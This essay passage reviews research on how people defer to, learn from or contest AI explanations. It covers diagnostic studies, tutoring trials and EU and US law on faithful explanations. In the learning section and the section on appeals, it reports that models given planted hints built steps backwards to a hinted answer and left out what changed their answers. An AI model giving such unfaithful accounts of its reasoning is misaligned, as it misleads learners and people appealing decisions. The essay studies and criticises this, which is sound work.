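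The two groups are hard to compare for other reasons too. Lay people chose between two options, while physicians chose among hundreds of diseases, and no physician judged the moles. The two groups also read different explanations, because the researchers asked GPT-4V to address either a lay person or a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology.

### Who defers to the AI

The medical students and physicians did the same task, so its difficulty didn't differ between the groups. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right on an image that the AI got wrong. Adjusted for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Across both groups combined, it was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

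In the paper, deference was significantly less common among participants with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with one to three. It was not significantly less common among those with five to ten years or more than 20, though few participants had more than 20 years, so that comparison means little. These results don't fully support Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience increased directly with clinical experience. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking predicted deference more clearly than years of practice did.

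The study also found that people who did worse on their own deferred more to the AI. Without the AI, deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 percentage points. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

Part of this relationship follows from how deference was defined. Each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. With two such images, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both and being counted as deferential. One who was right half the time would have a 25% chance. Low skill therefore makes people look deferential even when they ignore the AI. The same problem may affect the comparison with students if they were less accurate than physicians to begin with.

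*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of investment advice, measured both trust in the AI and how far people moved towards its recommendation. People with less investment expertise moved further, reconsidered more and felt more influenced. Those with more expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust, so a researcher who used only a trust questionnaire might have wrongly concluded that they were more easily swayed. The analysis was exploratory, but it supports the idea that less knowledgeable people give an AI's advice more weight.

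Novices can reasonably give an AI's advice more weight than experts do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had no tutoring background on decisions about tutoring. The novices accepted more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall because the AI was right often enough. When the AI gave written reasons, people were less likely to reject its suggestions, whether right or wrong.

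Physicians can also become less cautious when they see the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, as participants did in half of Xu and colleagues' conditions. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any kind of support. But with 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, 19 points is only about four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

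### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, late 2025) tested 101 American radiologists on cases in their own specialty. They had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read a short description and one or two scans for each of 20 real cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then typed a diagnosis as free text.

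One group of radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short answer named one diagnosis, with few or no reasons. The list gave five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, with a brief comment on each. The step-by-step explanation named one diagnosis and gave the findings that supported it. GPT-4 produced both the diagnoses and the reasons, so the reasons were self-explanations.

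Radiologists who were given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked without AI (p = 0.001), 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those given lists (p = 0.004). Neither short answers nor lists significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

Unlike the skin study, this one recorded how often doctors adopted the AI's diagnosis, including when it was wrong.

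| Format of the advice | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct. For the lists, it refers to the diagnosis listed first.

Radiologists followed wrong advice more than twice as often when it came at the top of a list, even though the alternatives could have reminded them of other possibilities. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five gives an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that are not on it. GPT-4's wording may have added to this. In the paper's example, it labels the first diagnosis "Best Fit" and uses its comments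 on the other four to explain why they are less likely. Such a list looks balanced but favors its first entry, much as a one-sided explanation favors its answer.

The researchers also say that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with lists. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when the AI gave step-by-step explanations and 25.0% to 30.6% when it gave short answers, so the added reasoning did not help them reject wrong diagnoses.

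It is also unclear whether the experts tested the reasoning. With step-by-step explanations, they accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained an error and 90.8% when it did not. In the printed example, a woman has a mass in an eye that has been blind for years, and GPT-4 correctly diagnoses a melanoma of the eye that has spread. One of its steps is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gives no pathology result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. A radiologist who recognises the disease from the other findings doesn't need that step. Experts may often work this way, checking the diagnosis against the scan and their own knowledge and paying less attention to the argument. With the other two formats, however, they accepted correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was incorrect, by 9 to 13 percentage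 points.

Part of the advantage over short answers came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain step by step raised its number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten correct diagnoses, so the extra one could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. Step-by-step explanations still had a significant advantage (p = 0.016) in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

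The explanations had no significant effect in another check, which covered only cases where the advice was equally correct or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with short answers. Even the group without AI reached 77.6% on these fairly easy cases, so there was little room for a difference to appear. When the researchers instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the gain over short answers was no longer significant (p = 0.081). Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones could have shifted the result. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

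### Why the two physician studies differ

Written explanations came last for primary care physicians and first for radiologists, possibly because the two groups were not equally expert in their tasks. Primary care physicians know medicine, but most had great difficulty naming a skin disease from a photograph. Xu describes checking the AI against a diagnosis already in mind, which the radiologists could usually do but someone with no good candidate of her own could not.

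The two groups also had different things to check in the explanations. Many of GPT-4's steps referred to facts in the case description, such as how long the patient had been blind, which a doctor could confirm in seconds. GPT-4V's short bullet points described features of a photograph, which are open to interpretation. GPT-4V also had to explain another program's verdict and could not correct it, whereas GPT-4 made its own diagnoses, which improved slightly when it had to explain them.

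The studies may also disagree less than they seem. The skin study estimated an effect of −8.1 points for a written explanation compared with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval −20.7 to +4.4). The radiology study estimated an effect of +7.2 points for step-by-step explanations compared with short answers (interval +0.3 to +14.2). A true benefit of one to four points would be compatible with both.

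A third study found a benefit of about that size. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations accompanied them (p = 0.013). But only 34 improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Even among specialists in the right field, then, an average gain is a poor guide to how an explanation will affect a particular doctor.

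### Outside medicine

Knowledge of AI might also protect readers by making them suspicious of fluent text. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 20 people, some of them AI specialists, to rate answers to questions about two prediction programs, one for assessing loan applications and one for assessing diabetes risk. For each question, participants compared an answer built from a fixed template with one written by a language model.

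Overall, raters found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Lay people also rated them as more factually correct, but specialists rated them as less so. One would expect this difference if lay people, but not specialists, take fluency as a sign of accuracy.

This result doesn't show that the specialists were right. Within each group, people barely agreed about which answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the specialists scored 0.02 and the most consistent lay raters 0.04. The instructions also told everyone to count any information missing from the supplied material as incorrect, even if it was plausible. Specialists may have been better at detecting added information, or they may have expected a language model to make things up. General suspicion of AI lowers trust in both right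 and wrong answers, but telling them apart takes knowledge of the subject.

The software professionals in *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) had such knowledge. Programs often fail at boundaries, where a tiny change in the input changes the result. For example, an email address with one dot between two letters is valid, but one with two dots in a row is not. GPT-4.1 wrote short explanations of 20 such boundaries, and 27 professionals rated them without knowing that an AI had written them. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative.

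One explanation, of a simple program that handles dates, contained an invented claim. The professionals noticed that something was wrong and gave the explanation a median rating of 2 out of 5 for usefulness. But their median rating for correctness was 3, meaning that the typical reader neither agreed nor disagreed that it was accurate. Most of the professionals had only some familiarity with this kind of testing or none, so their jobs were again a rough guide to how well they knew the task.

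Evidence from privacy law is thinner. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, built a tool in which GPT-4o grades a website's privacy policy and explains the grades. In a test with 22 people, they distinguished three kinds of user: people with prior knowledge, who inspected the grades critically; novices, who explored the policies with the tool's guidance; and people who only wanted a quick summary. They expect the last two groups to be misled more easily by a convincing justification of a wrong grade, but did not measure this. Some participants did notice that the explanations were generic and sounded much the same for good and bad grades, which people without legal training can notice if they compare several explanations.

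### Fitting the explanation to the reader

An obvious response to differences this large is to write separate explanations for novices and experts. Freiberger and colleagues' tool lets users choose between beginner, basic and expert explanations. The software professionals wanted explanations whose depth matched the reader's expertise. Xu and colleagues go further and warn that using a single format for everyone could be hazardous in medicine.

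Tailoring an explanation can inform readers by giving them something they can check. Marta can't judge whether a summary of tax law is complete, but she knows her own circumstances. An explanation for her could read, "The refusal depends on whether you have another place of work. Do you have one?" Her answer would expose the mistake. The same explanation would be of little use to her tax adviser, who would rather have the number of the legal provision to look up.

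Tailoring an explanation can also remove information a reader needs to object to it. The skin study prompted GPT-4V to explain each verdict to a lay person using the standard list of warning signs, to mention only the signs it was certain of, and to skip those without visual evidence. These instructions are sensible for keeping an explanation short and clear, but if a mole showed two of the signs and lacked the others, readers learned only about the two. A doctor might notice the omission, but the lay readers for whom the text was supposedly designed were less likely to.

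Matching the reader's language has a similar risk. In work by Szymanski and others, cited by Freiberger and colleagues, lay people often agreed with a language model's judgements in specialist fields, while experts disagreed more. Telling the model to act as an expert brought its judgements somewhat closer to the experts' and further from those of lay people, who generally prefer less technical language. A developer could adjust explanations for each group until both approved, but approval from people who can't judge the content is weak evidence that it is right.

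An experiment could test whether tailoring an explanation informs readers or persuades them. Researchers would give similar readers tailored and untailored explanations of the same answers, some right and some wrong. Tailoring would be informing readers if it helped them accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, and persuading them if it led them to accept more of both. None of these studies made that comparison. *Annie, Are You Okay?* came closest, by adapting the style of investment advice or its context to the reader. It found no sign that the adaptation affected people with less expertise differently from people with more. However, each version had only 36 to 52 highly expert participants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

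Xu and colleagues propose showing the public how uncertain the AI is in each case, and perhaps replacing written explanations with similar photographs because these invite comparison. Their results only weakly support using photographs. Lay people lost 17.0 points on the AI's mistakes with similar photographs and 21.1 with written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.389), and they lost less than in either case when shown only the AI's diagnosis. For clinicians, Xu and colleagues suggest a brief rationale in routine cases and more evidence, including features that conflict with the AI's diagnosis, when the clinician disagrees with it. This would give the conflicting evidence to the readers best able to find it themselves, although lay people would need it more because they seldom can.

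## Explanations for people who want to learn

A patient with a suspicious mole needs one correct diagnosis, but a medical student also has to judge the next mole, eventually without the AI. Even if the diagnosis is correct, a false reason for it would harm the student later, as the false tax rule would harm Marta. Learners therefore need explanations that are true, complete enough to use on the next case, and suited to what they already know. The explanation doesn't have to report how the model reached its answer.

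An explanation needs to suit what the learner already knows because, as *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* points out, learners rebuild knowledge themselves rather than receiving it intact from a teacher. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, gives the example of explaining division with limits, a concept from calculus, to a student who has never seen a fraction. The explanation could be true and still useless to that student. Other explanations leave out too much. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams and found that the faulty explanations were often insufficient for the question and the course's goals rather than plainly wrong.

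Claude's sum shows why a learner can do without a faithful explanation. If a child asks how to add 36 and 59, a faithful account would describe Claude's two paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit. To copy them, the child would need an estimate good enough to rule out 85 and 105, and couldn't learn from the account how to make one. With the school method, which Claude gives as its explanation, the child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Each step uses a sum the child already knows, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. If so, this imitation makes its explanation both unfaithful and good for teaching. A faithful explanation would be more useful only to someone studying how language models add.

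An unfaithful explanation can still harm a learner if the model has fitted the steps to an answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard problem with a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer. If the hint is wrong, at least one of those steps is also wrong, and a student may learn it. But a teacher can find the false step by reading the explanation, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

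### Explanations compared with bare answers

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), about 1,200 people recruited online practised maths questions like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Some had to attempt the problem before they got this help, and others got it first. Everyone then answered new but similar questions without help.

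Kumar and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first, though the others benefited too. Participants had also adopted the strategies in the explanations, which suggests that the content helped and not just the extra reading time.

The researchers tested two styles of explanation. In one example, GPT-4 without special instructions gave a correct but obscure formula to memorise. When told to act like a human tutor, it suggested choosing a value for the unspecified number in the problem, which made the problem easier to solve. The tutor style looked slightly better on the test, but the evidence was weak. The Decoder notes that the study measured only short-term learning.

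A newer experiment found less benefit. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences, after screening out anyone who could already do it. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate on one side that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

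Participants attempted three such problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, and a second also saw a standard explanation. A third group saw the standard explanation and, if they had made a mistake, a few sentences about the mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. After each mistake, the fourth group answered questions from the same model, which were meant to help them correct the mistake themselves. The model gave them the answer if they hadn't corrected it after six replies. Everyone then rated the session and took a test without the AI. The scores in the table are for harder versions of the practice problems, and the ratings run from 1 to 6.

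| Help after each attempt | Practice time (minutes) | Test score | Felt well prepared | Found the feedback helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 | 41% | 3.80 | 4.18 |
| Standard explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 3.85 | 4.43 |
| Standard and personal explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Questions from the tutor | 13.3 | 54% | 4.67 | 5.03 |

The three groups that got more than the answer did not score significantly higher than the group that got only the answer (p = 0.094). With about 100 people in each group, the standard explanation's seven-point lead is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 17 points, so this result doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn as much by comparing their own equation with the correct one as from an explanation. Personal explanations did not significantly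 improve on standard ones, perhaps because participants had to read both.

The questions worked better. One participant began with x + 2y = 500, leaving out the whole side that contained the gate. The tutor asked how much fencing the yard would need with no gate, and later whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then wrote the correct equation. Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors this way. They scored nine points higher than the average of the two explanation groups (p = 0.048), but did not do significantly better on two other test questions that went beyond the practice problems. They also spent almost twice as long practising, so extra practice problems might have helped the other groups just as much.

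### Trials of whole tutors

Most classroom trials change much besides the explanation. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) varied whether students had access to a chatbot and whether it gave out answers. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

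KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students using a version that gave hints without revealing the answer solved 127% more practice problems, but only matched the students who had practised without ChatGPT on the test. The practice results alone would have suggested that both chatbots worked.

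The Hechinger Report says that students often just asked ChatGPT for the answer, and that its mistakes may also have contributed to the lower scores. The trial is therefore good evidence that students learn less when they can skip the work, but it provides little evidence about students who read an explanation after trying a problem.

In the Harvard physics trial, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*) compared lessons from an AI tutor with classes in which students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Each of the 194 undergraduates had one lesson of each kind. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, reports that they learned significantly more in less time with the AI.

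Both kinds of lesson used the same activities, and Kestin gave the AI tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, according to KQED. The tutor also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. So students in both settings got much the same explanations, partly written by their teacher. The result supports delivering good teaching material one-to-one more than it supports explanations that a model generates by itself.

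*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, compared written hints with conversation in a trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform either showed a hint prepared for that mistake or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A person approved or edited every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

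When pupils tried the same question again, 65.4% succeeded after a hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM. The gap between the hint and the chats was much smaller on the first question of the next topic, which pupils answered without help, with success rates of 56.2%, 60.7% and 66.2%. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on that question has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. Apparently, pupils who can redo a question right after discussing it have not always learned something they can use elsewhere.

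Students may also ignore a tutor that waits for them to ask. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) of Khanmigo, an AI tutor used in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 American middle schools. The typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.32 standard deviations.

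### The feeling of having learned

Asher and colleagues measured both what people learned and what they thought they had learned. The two groups that saw explanations rated the feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did, averaging 4.60 compared with 4.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also averaged 45% on the test, compared with 41%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

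People given personal explanations felt better prepared than people given standard ones but scored six points lower on the test. Neither difference is statistically significant, so we can't conclude that personal explanations mislead learners about their progress. Still, someone designing a course could easily choose the wrong version by relying on student ratings.

Across all four groups, how well prepared people felt correlated 0.31 with their test scores and 0.66 with how interesting they found the session. Participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, which probably raises the second correlation. Even so, feeling ready for a test after an explanation is only a weak predictor of how well someone will do.

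People who feel they have learned from an explanation can be right. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised both people's sense of having learned and their actual scores. But false explanations can produce much the same feeling, so a learner needs some other way to tell whether a particular explanation is sound.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, give feedback on physics solutions by entrants to the German Physics Olympiad, who are keen and often strong students. The feedback contained an error on 13 of the 64 problems that received it, but only two students pointed out errors in their written comments. Comments were optional, so others may have noticed errors without reporting them. But on the most popular problem, students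 rated the correctness of faulty feedback at 4.0 out of 5 and of sound feedback at 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students also rarely reject explanations in conversation. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), an AI discussed common physics misconceptions with students. About 20% of the chats contained at least one inaccurate statement about physics, but students declined to accept the AI's explanation in fewer than 8%. Even if every refusal came in a chat with an inaccuracy, students refused the explanation in only about two out of five such chats.

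Learners can miss a chatbot's errors even when they have reference material and are paid to report problems. Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 participants had an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not.

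Participants had access to the chatbot while solving these problems, so part of the drop may come from copying wrong answers. Undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and participants' belief in their ability. However, the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Kumar and colleagues found a milder effect. In their second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these explanations learned less than people who saw correct ones, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. An explanation with a multiplication error can still teach a sound method, whereas Li and colleagues' chatbot made errors in the facts participants were there to learn.

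Noticing an error can even help people learn. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave twelve maths problems to 252 learners in four groups. Three groups got feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth got none. Learners answered the same questions before and after. The groups whose feedback was always correct or always wrong both improved significantly, and more than the group without feedback. The researchers think that people with wrong feedback noticed the errors and spent longer working things out.

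The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Feedback that is sometimes right may be harder to dismiss, though the difference between the groups could be chance. Current assistants are right far more than half the time on school mathematics, so learners see fewer errors but also have less reason to check for them.

### Who can do the checking

Beginners are the people who most need explanations, but they are also the least able to check them. Some participants in Li and colleagues' study checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already believed, which doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject or is mistaken about it. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. People with less prior knowledge also had larger drops in accuracy when they encountered errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, medical students similarly deferred to a diagnostic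 AI more than physicians did.

Tiffany Li suggests keeping such chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept, and using them later for revision. This would reduce the risk but also withhold explanations when students need them most. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a follow-up study, tested changes to the chatbot's style. Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers but did not consistently learn more.

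A better option is for someone other than the learner to check the explanations. In the LearnLM trial, tutors read all 3,617 of the model's draft messages and found only five factual errors. They changed about a quarter of the messages, most often to adjust the pace or tone. Checking still takes a tutor's time, but most of the tutors said the drafts were most useful for helping several pupils at once. The task was also easier than the one in the Olympiad study, because the model's instructions included the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

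Showing students a teacher's solution directly is more reliable than giving it to a model to use in its feedback. When Maus and colleagues included expert solutions in GPT-4o's instructions, a fifth of its feedback still contained errors. In two cases, it marked a correct approach as wrong because the student had placed the coordinate axes differently. Asher and colleagues' results suggest that beginners can learn a good deal from seeing the correct answer after an attempt.

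Step-by-step checking works if students already have the skills involved, as they did in the September 2026 study of faulty solutions. For beginners, a program can check the result instead. Asher and colleagues' software scored each equation numerically and accepted any correct form, so its scores did not depend on what a language model had told the participant.

Exercises can expose a false rule only if it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a student learns from an explanation that a side with an opening needs no fence. For a field beside a river, where one whole side needs no fence, this rule gives the correct equation, x + 2y = 200. She could solve ten river problems correctly and feel that she had understood. The first problem with a gate would show her that she had not, so whoever sets the exercises has to think of including one.

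## Explanations for people who appeal, audit or debug

People who appeal, audit or debug a decision may need to know what actually produced it. Someone appealing against a refused loan or benefit has to decide what to dispute, a court or regulator has to decide whether the refusal was lawful, and a developer has to find the fault behind it. By contrast, a child who learns to carry the 1 from Claude's explanation loses nothing if Claude added the numbers another way.

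Suppose the tax office itself uses Marta's assistant to decide claims. It refuses her deduction and sends her the assistant's explanation, which cites the rule on private use and the guest bed. The argument against treating that text as the record of why the office refused has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To contest a decision, a person has to know its grounds.
2. A self-explanation may fail to state those grounds.
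3. A record of the grounds has to be reliable in each individual case.
4. Therefore, a self-explanation cannot serve as the record.

The first premise is too broad. If an appeal body decides the case afresh, Marta can win by proving that she has no other place of work, whatever the assistant relied on. She still needs some idea of the grounds to know what evidence to bring. Other challenges are about the grounds themselves. If a lender rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, the refusal can be unlawful even if her income would have justified it, and she can't make that case without finding out what the lender relied on.

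In experiments with planted hints, models often left out what changed their answers, which supports the second premise. The third premise matters because a person who appeals usually has only one decision to contest. If a model's explanations named the real cause nine times out of ten, a regulator could learn a lot from a thousand of them, but Marta still couldn't tell whether hers was one of the exceptions. The argument therefore succeeds for challenges that depend on the real grounds. It shows that someone has to confirm the explanation by other means, though the explanation may still be true and useful.

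### Reasons as commitments

One reply is that judges' written reasons are open to the same doubt, since people, including judges, can confidently give reasons that did not cause their choices. Appeal courts check whether the written reasons are true, lawful and sufficient, usually without investigating what the judge was thinking. The judge is committed to those reasons because the court can overturn the decision if they fail.

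A commitment of this kind would help Marta. If the tax office commits to the guest bed as its reason for refusing the deduction, she can move the bed out and claim again. The office then has to allow the deduction or give a new reason, which she can also challenge. The old accountant's note may have caused the first refusal, but the office can't refuse her again because of it without openly defending it.

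The assistant can't make this commitment by itself. If Marta asks again, it may give a different reason, and nobody is bound by either one. An official with the power to decide has to adopt the reason, use it to defend the refusal and apply it to similar cases.

Courts have accepted reasons drafted by someone other than the decision-maker. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's decision as a trainee lawyer in South Africa. The losing company argued that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to Milo. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work. But Milo had based the draft on the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then restructured it and made substantive edits. When a model recommends a refusal and writes the reasons, an official who merely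 signs them contributes much less than that arbitrator did.

Commitments also do little against selective treatment. Suppose a lender's model turns down people from one district more often than equally creditworthy people from elsewhere. The explanation for each refusal includes a true fact that the lender may lawfully consider, such as a short employment history. Each refusal survives an appeal that examines only the stated reason, even though the lender approves people from other districts with equally short employment histories. Revealing the problem requires comparing many cases, which an individual applicant usually can't do.

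The reply therefore works for appeals on the merits if an accountable person or organisation really adopts the reasons, but not for someone who suspects that the stated reason is a cover for another one.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If a contract or their consent permits the decision, they can also give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

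In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The case concerned credit scoring rather than a language model's account of itself, but CK's problem was similar to Marta's, because the explanation she was given did not account for the refusal.

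The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. It also has to explain the difference between the real assessment and the result it gave CK.

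The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible rationale that a model wrote after refusing an application would meet that requirement only if it were faithful, and the model's own account doesn't establish that. The explanation must also show people which of their personal data the system used. If the tax office's decision were fully automated and used the accountant's note, an explanation that mentioned only the bed would presumably be inadequate.

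However, the Court suggested that for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This approach suits language models quite well. A lender can measure the effect by rerunning the application with, say, a higher income, and repeating each version to allow for chance. It could then use a language model to put the measurements into plain words. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such a text can still leave out findings, read too much into them or invent causes. They recommend restricting the prompt and output format, and verifying the text.

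The ruling gives people less power to check the explanation themselves. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that CK could test whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt the proposal. If a company believes that some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A court may therefore be able to test an explanation that the person affected cannot check.

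Many organisations leave the final decision to an employee, who may follow the AI's recommendation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists access to essential services and the administration of justice.

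A model-written rationale could give an official a draft of the main elements of a decision to adopt, but it is a poor source for the AI's role. The model normally can't know whether the official saw the recommendation before reading the file, or ever departs from such recommendations. Article 86 also lacks the words "actually applied", so it may leave more room than the GDPR for reasons that justify a decision but didn't produce it.

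Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed other rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 without mentioning Article 86. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether someone can rely on the right before then. The amendments also mean that the Act will apply to systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that keeps an older scoring system unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

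Regulators have stronger tools than applicants. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access and explanations for the AI systems it supervises, including some built on general-purpose models. It can also fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company that forwards a model's account of itself without checking it risks a fine. Public bodies that enforce equality law can get documentation through the national authorities that supervise AI, and this could help them find the selective treatment that individual appeals miss.

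In the United States, lenders have long had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A model's explanation that cited a short employment history would fail this test if the model had relied on something else, even if the history was short.

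### When explanations discourage appeals

These laws give people explanations partly so that they can contest decisions, but an explanation can also make people less likely to do so. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

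On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The title of the press release overstates these results. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, people who got an explanation were close to neutral about the process and still leaned towards appealing. Learning how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as learning how it had reached its recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. A general description of the system might persuade people that it is usually reliable, but it can't show them whether the system made a mistake in their case.

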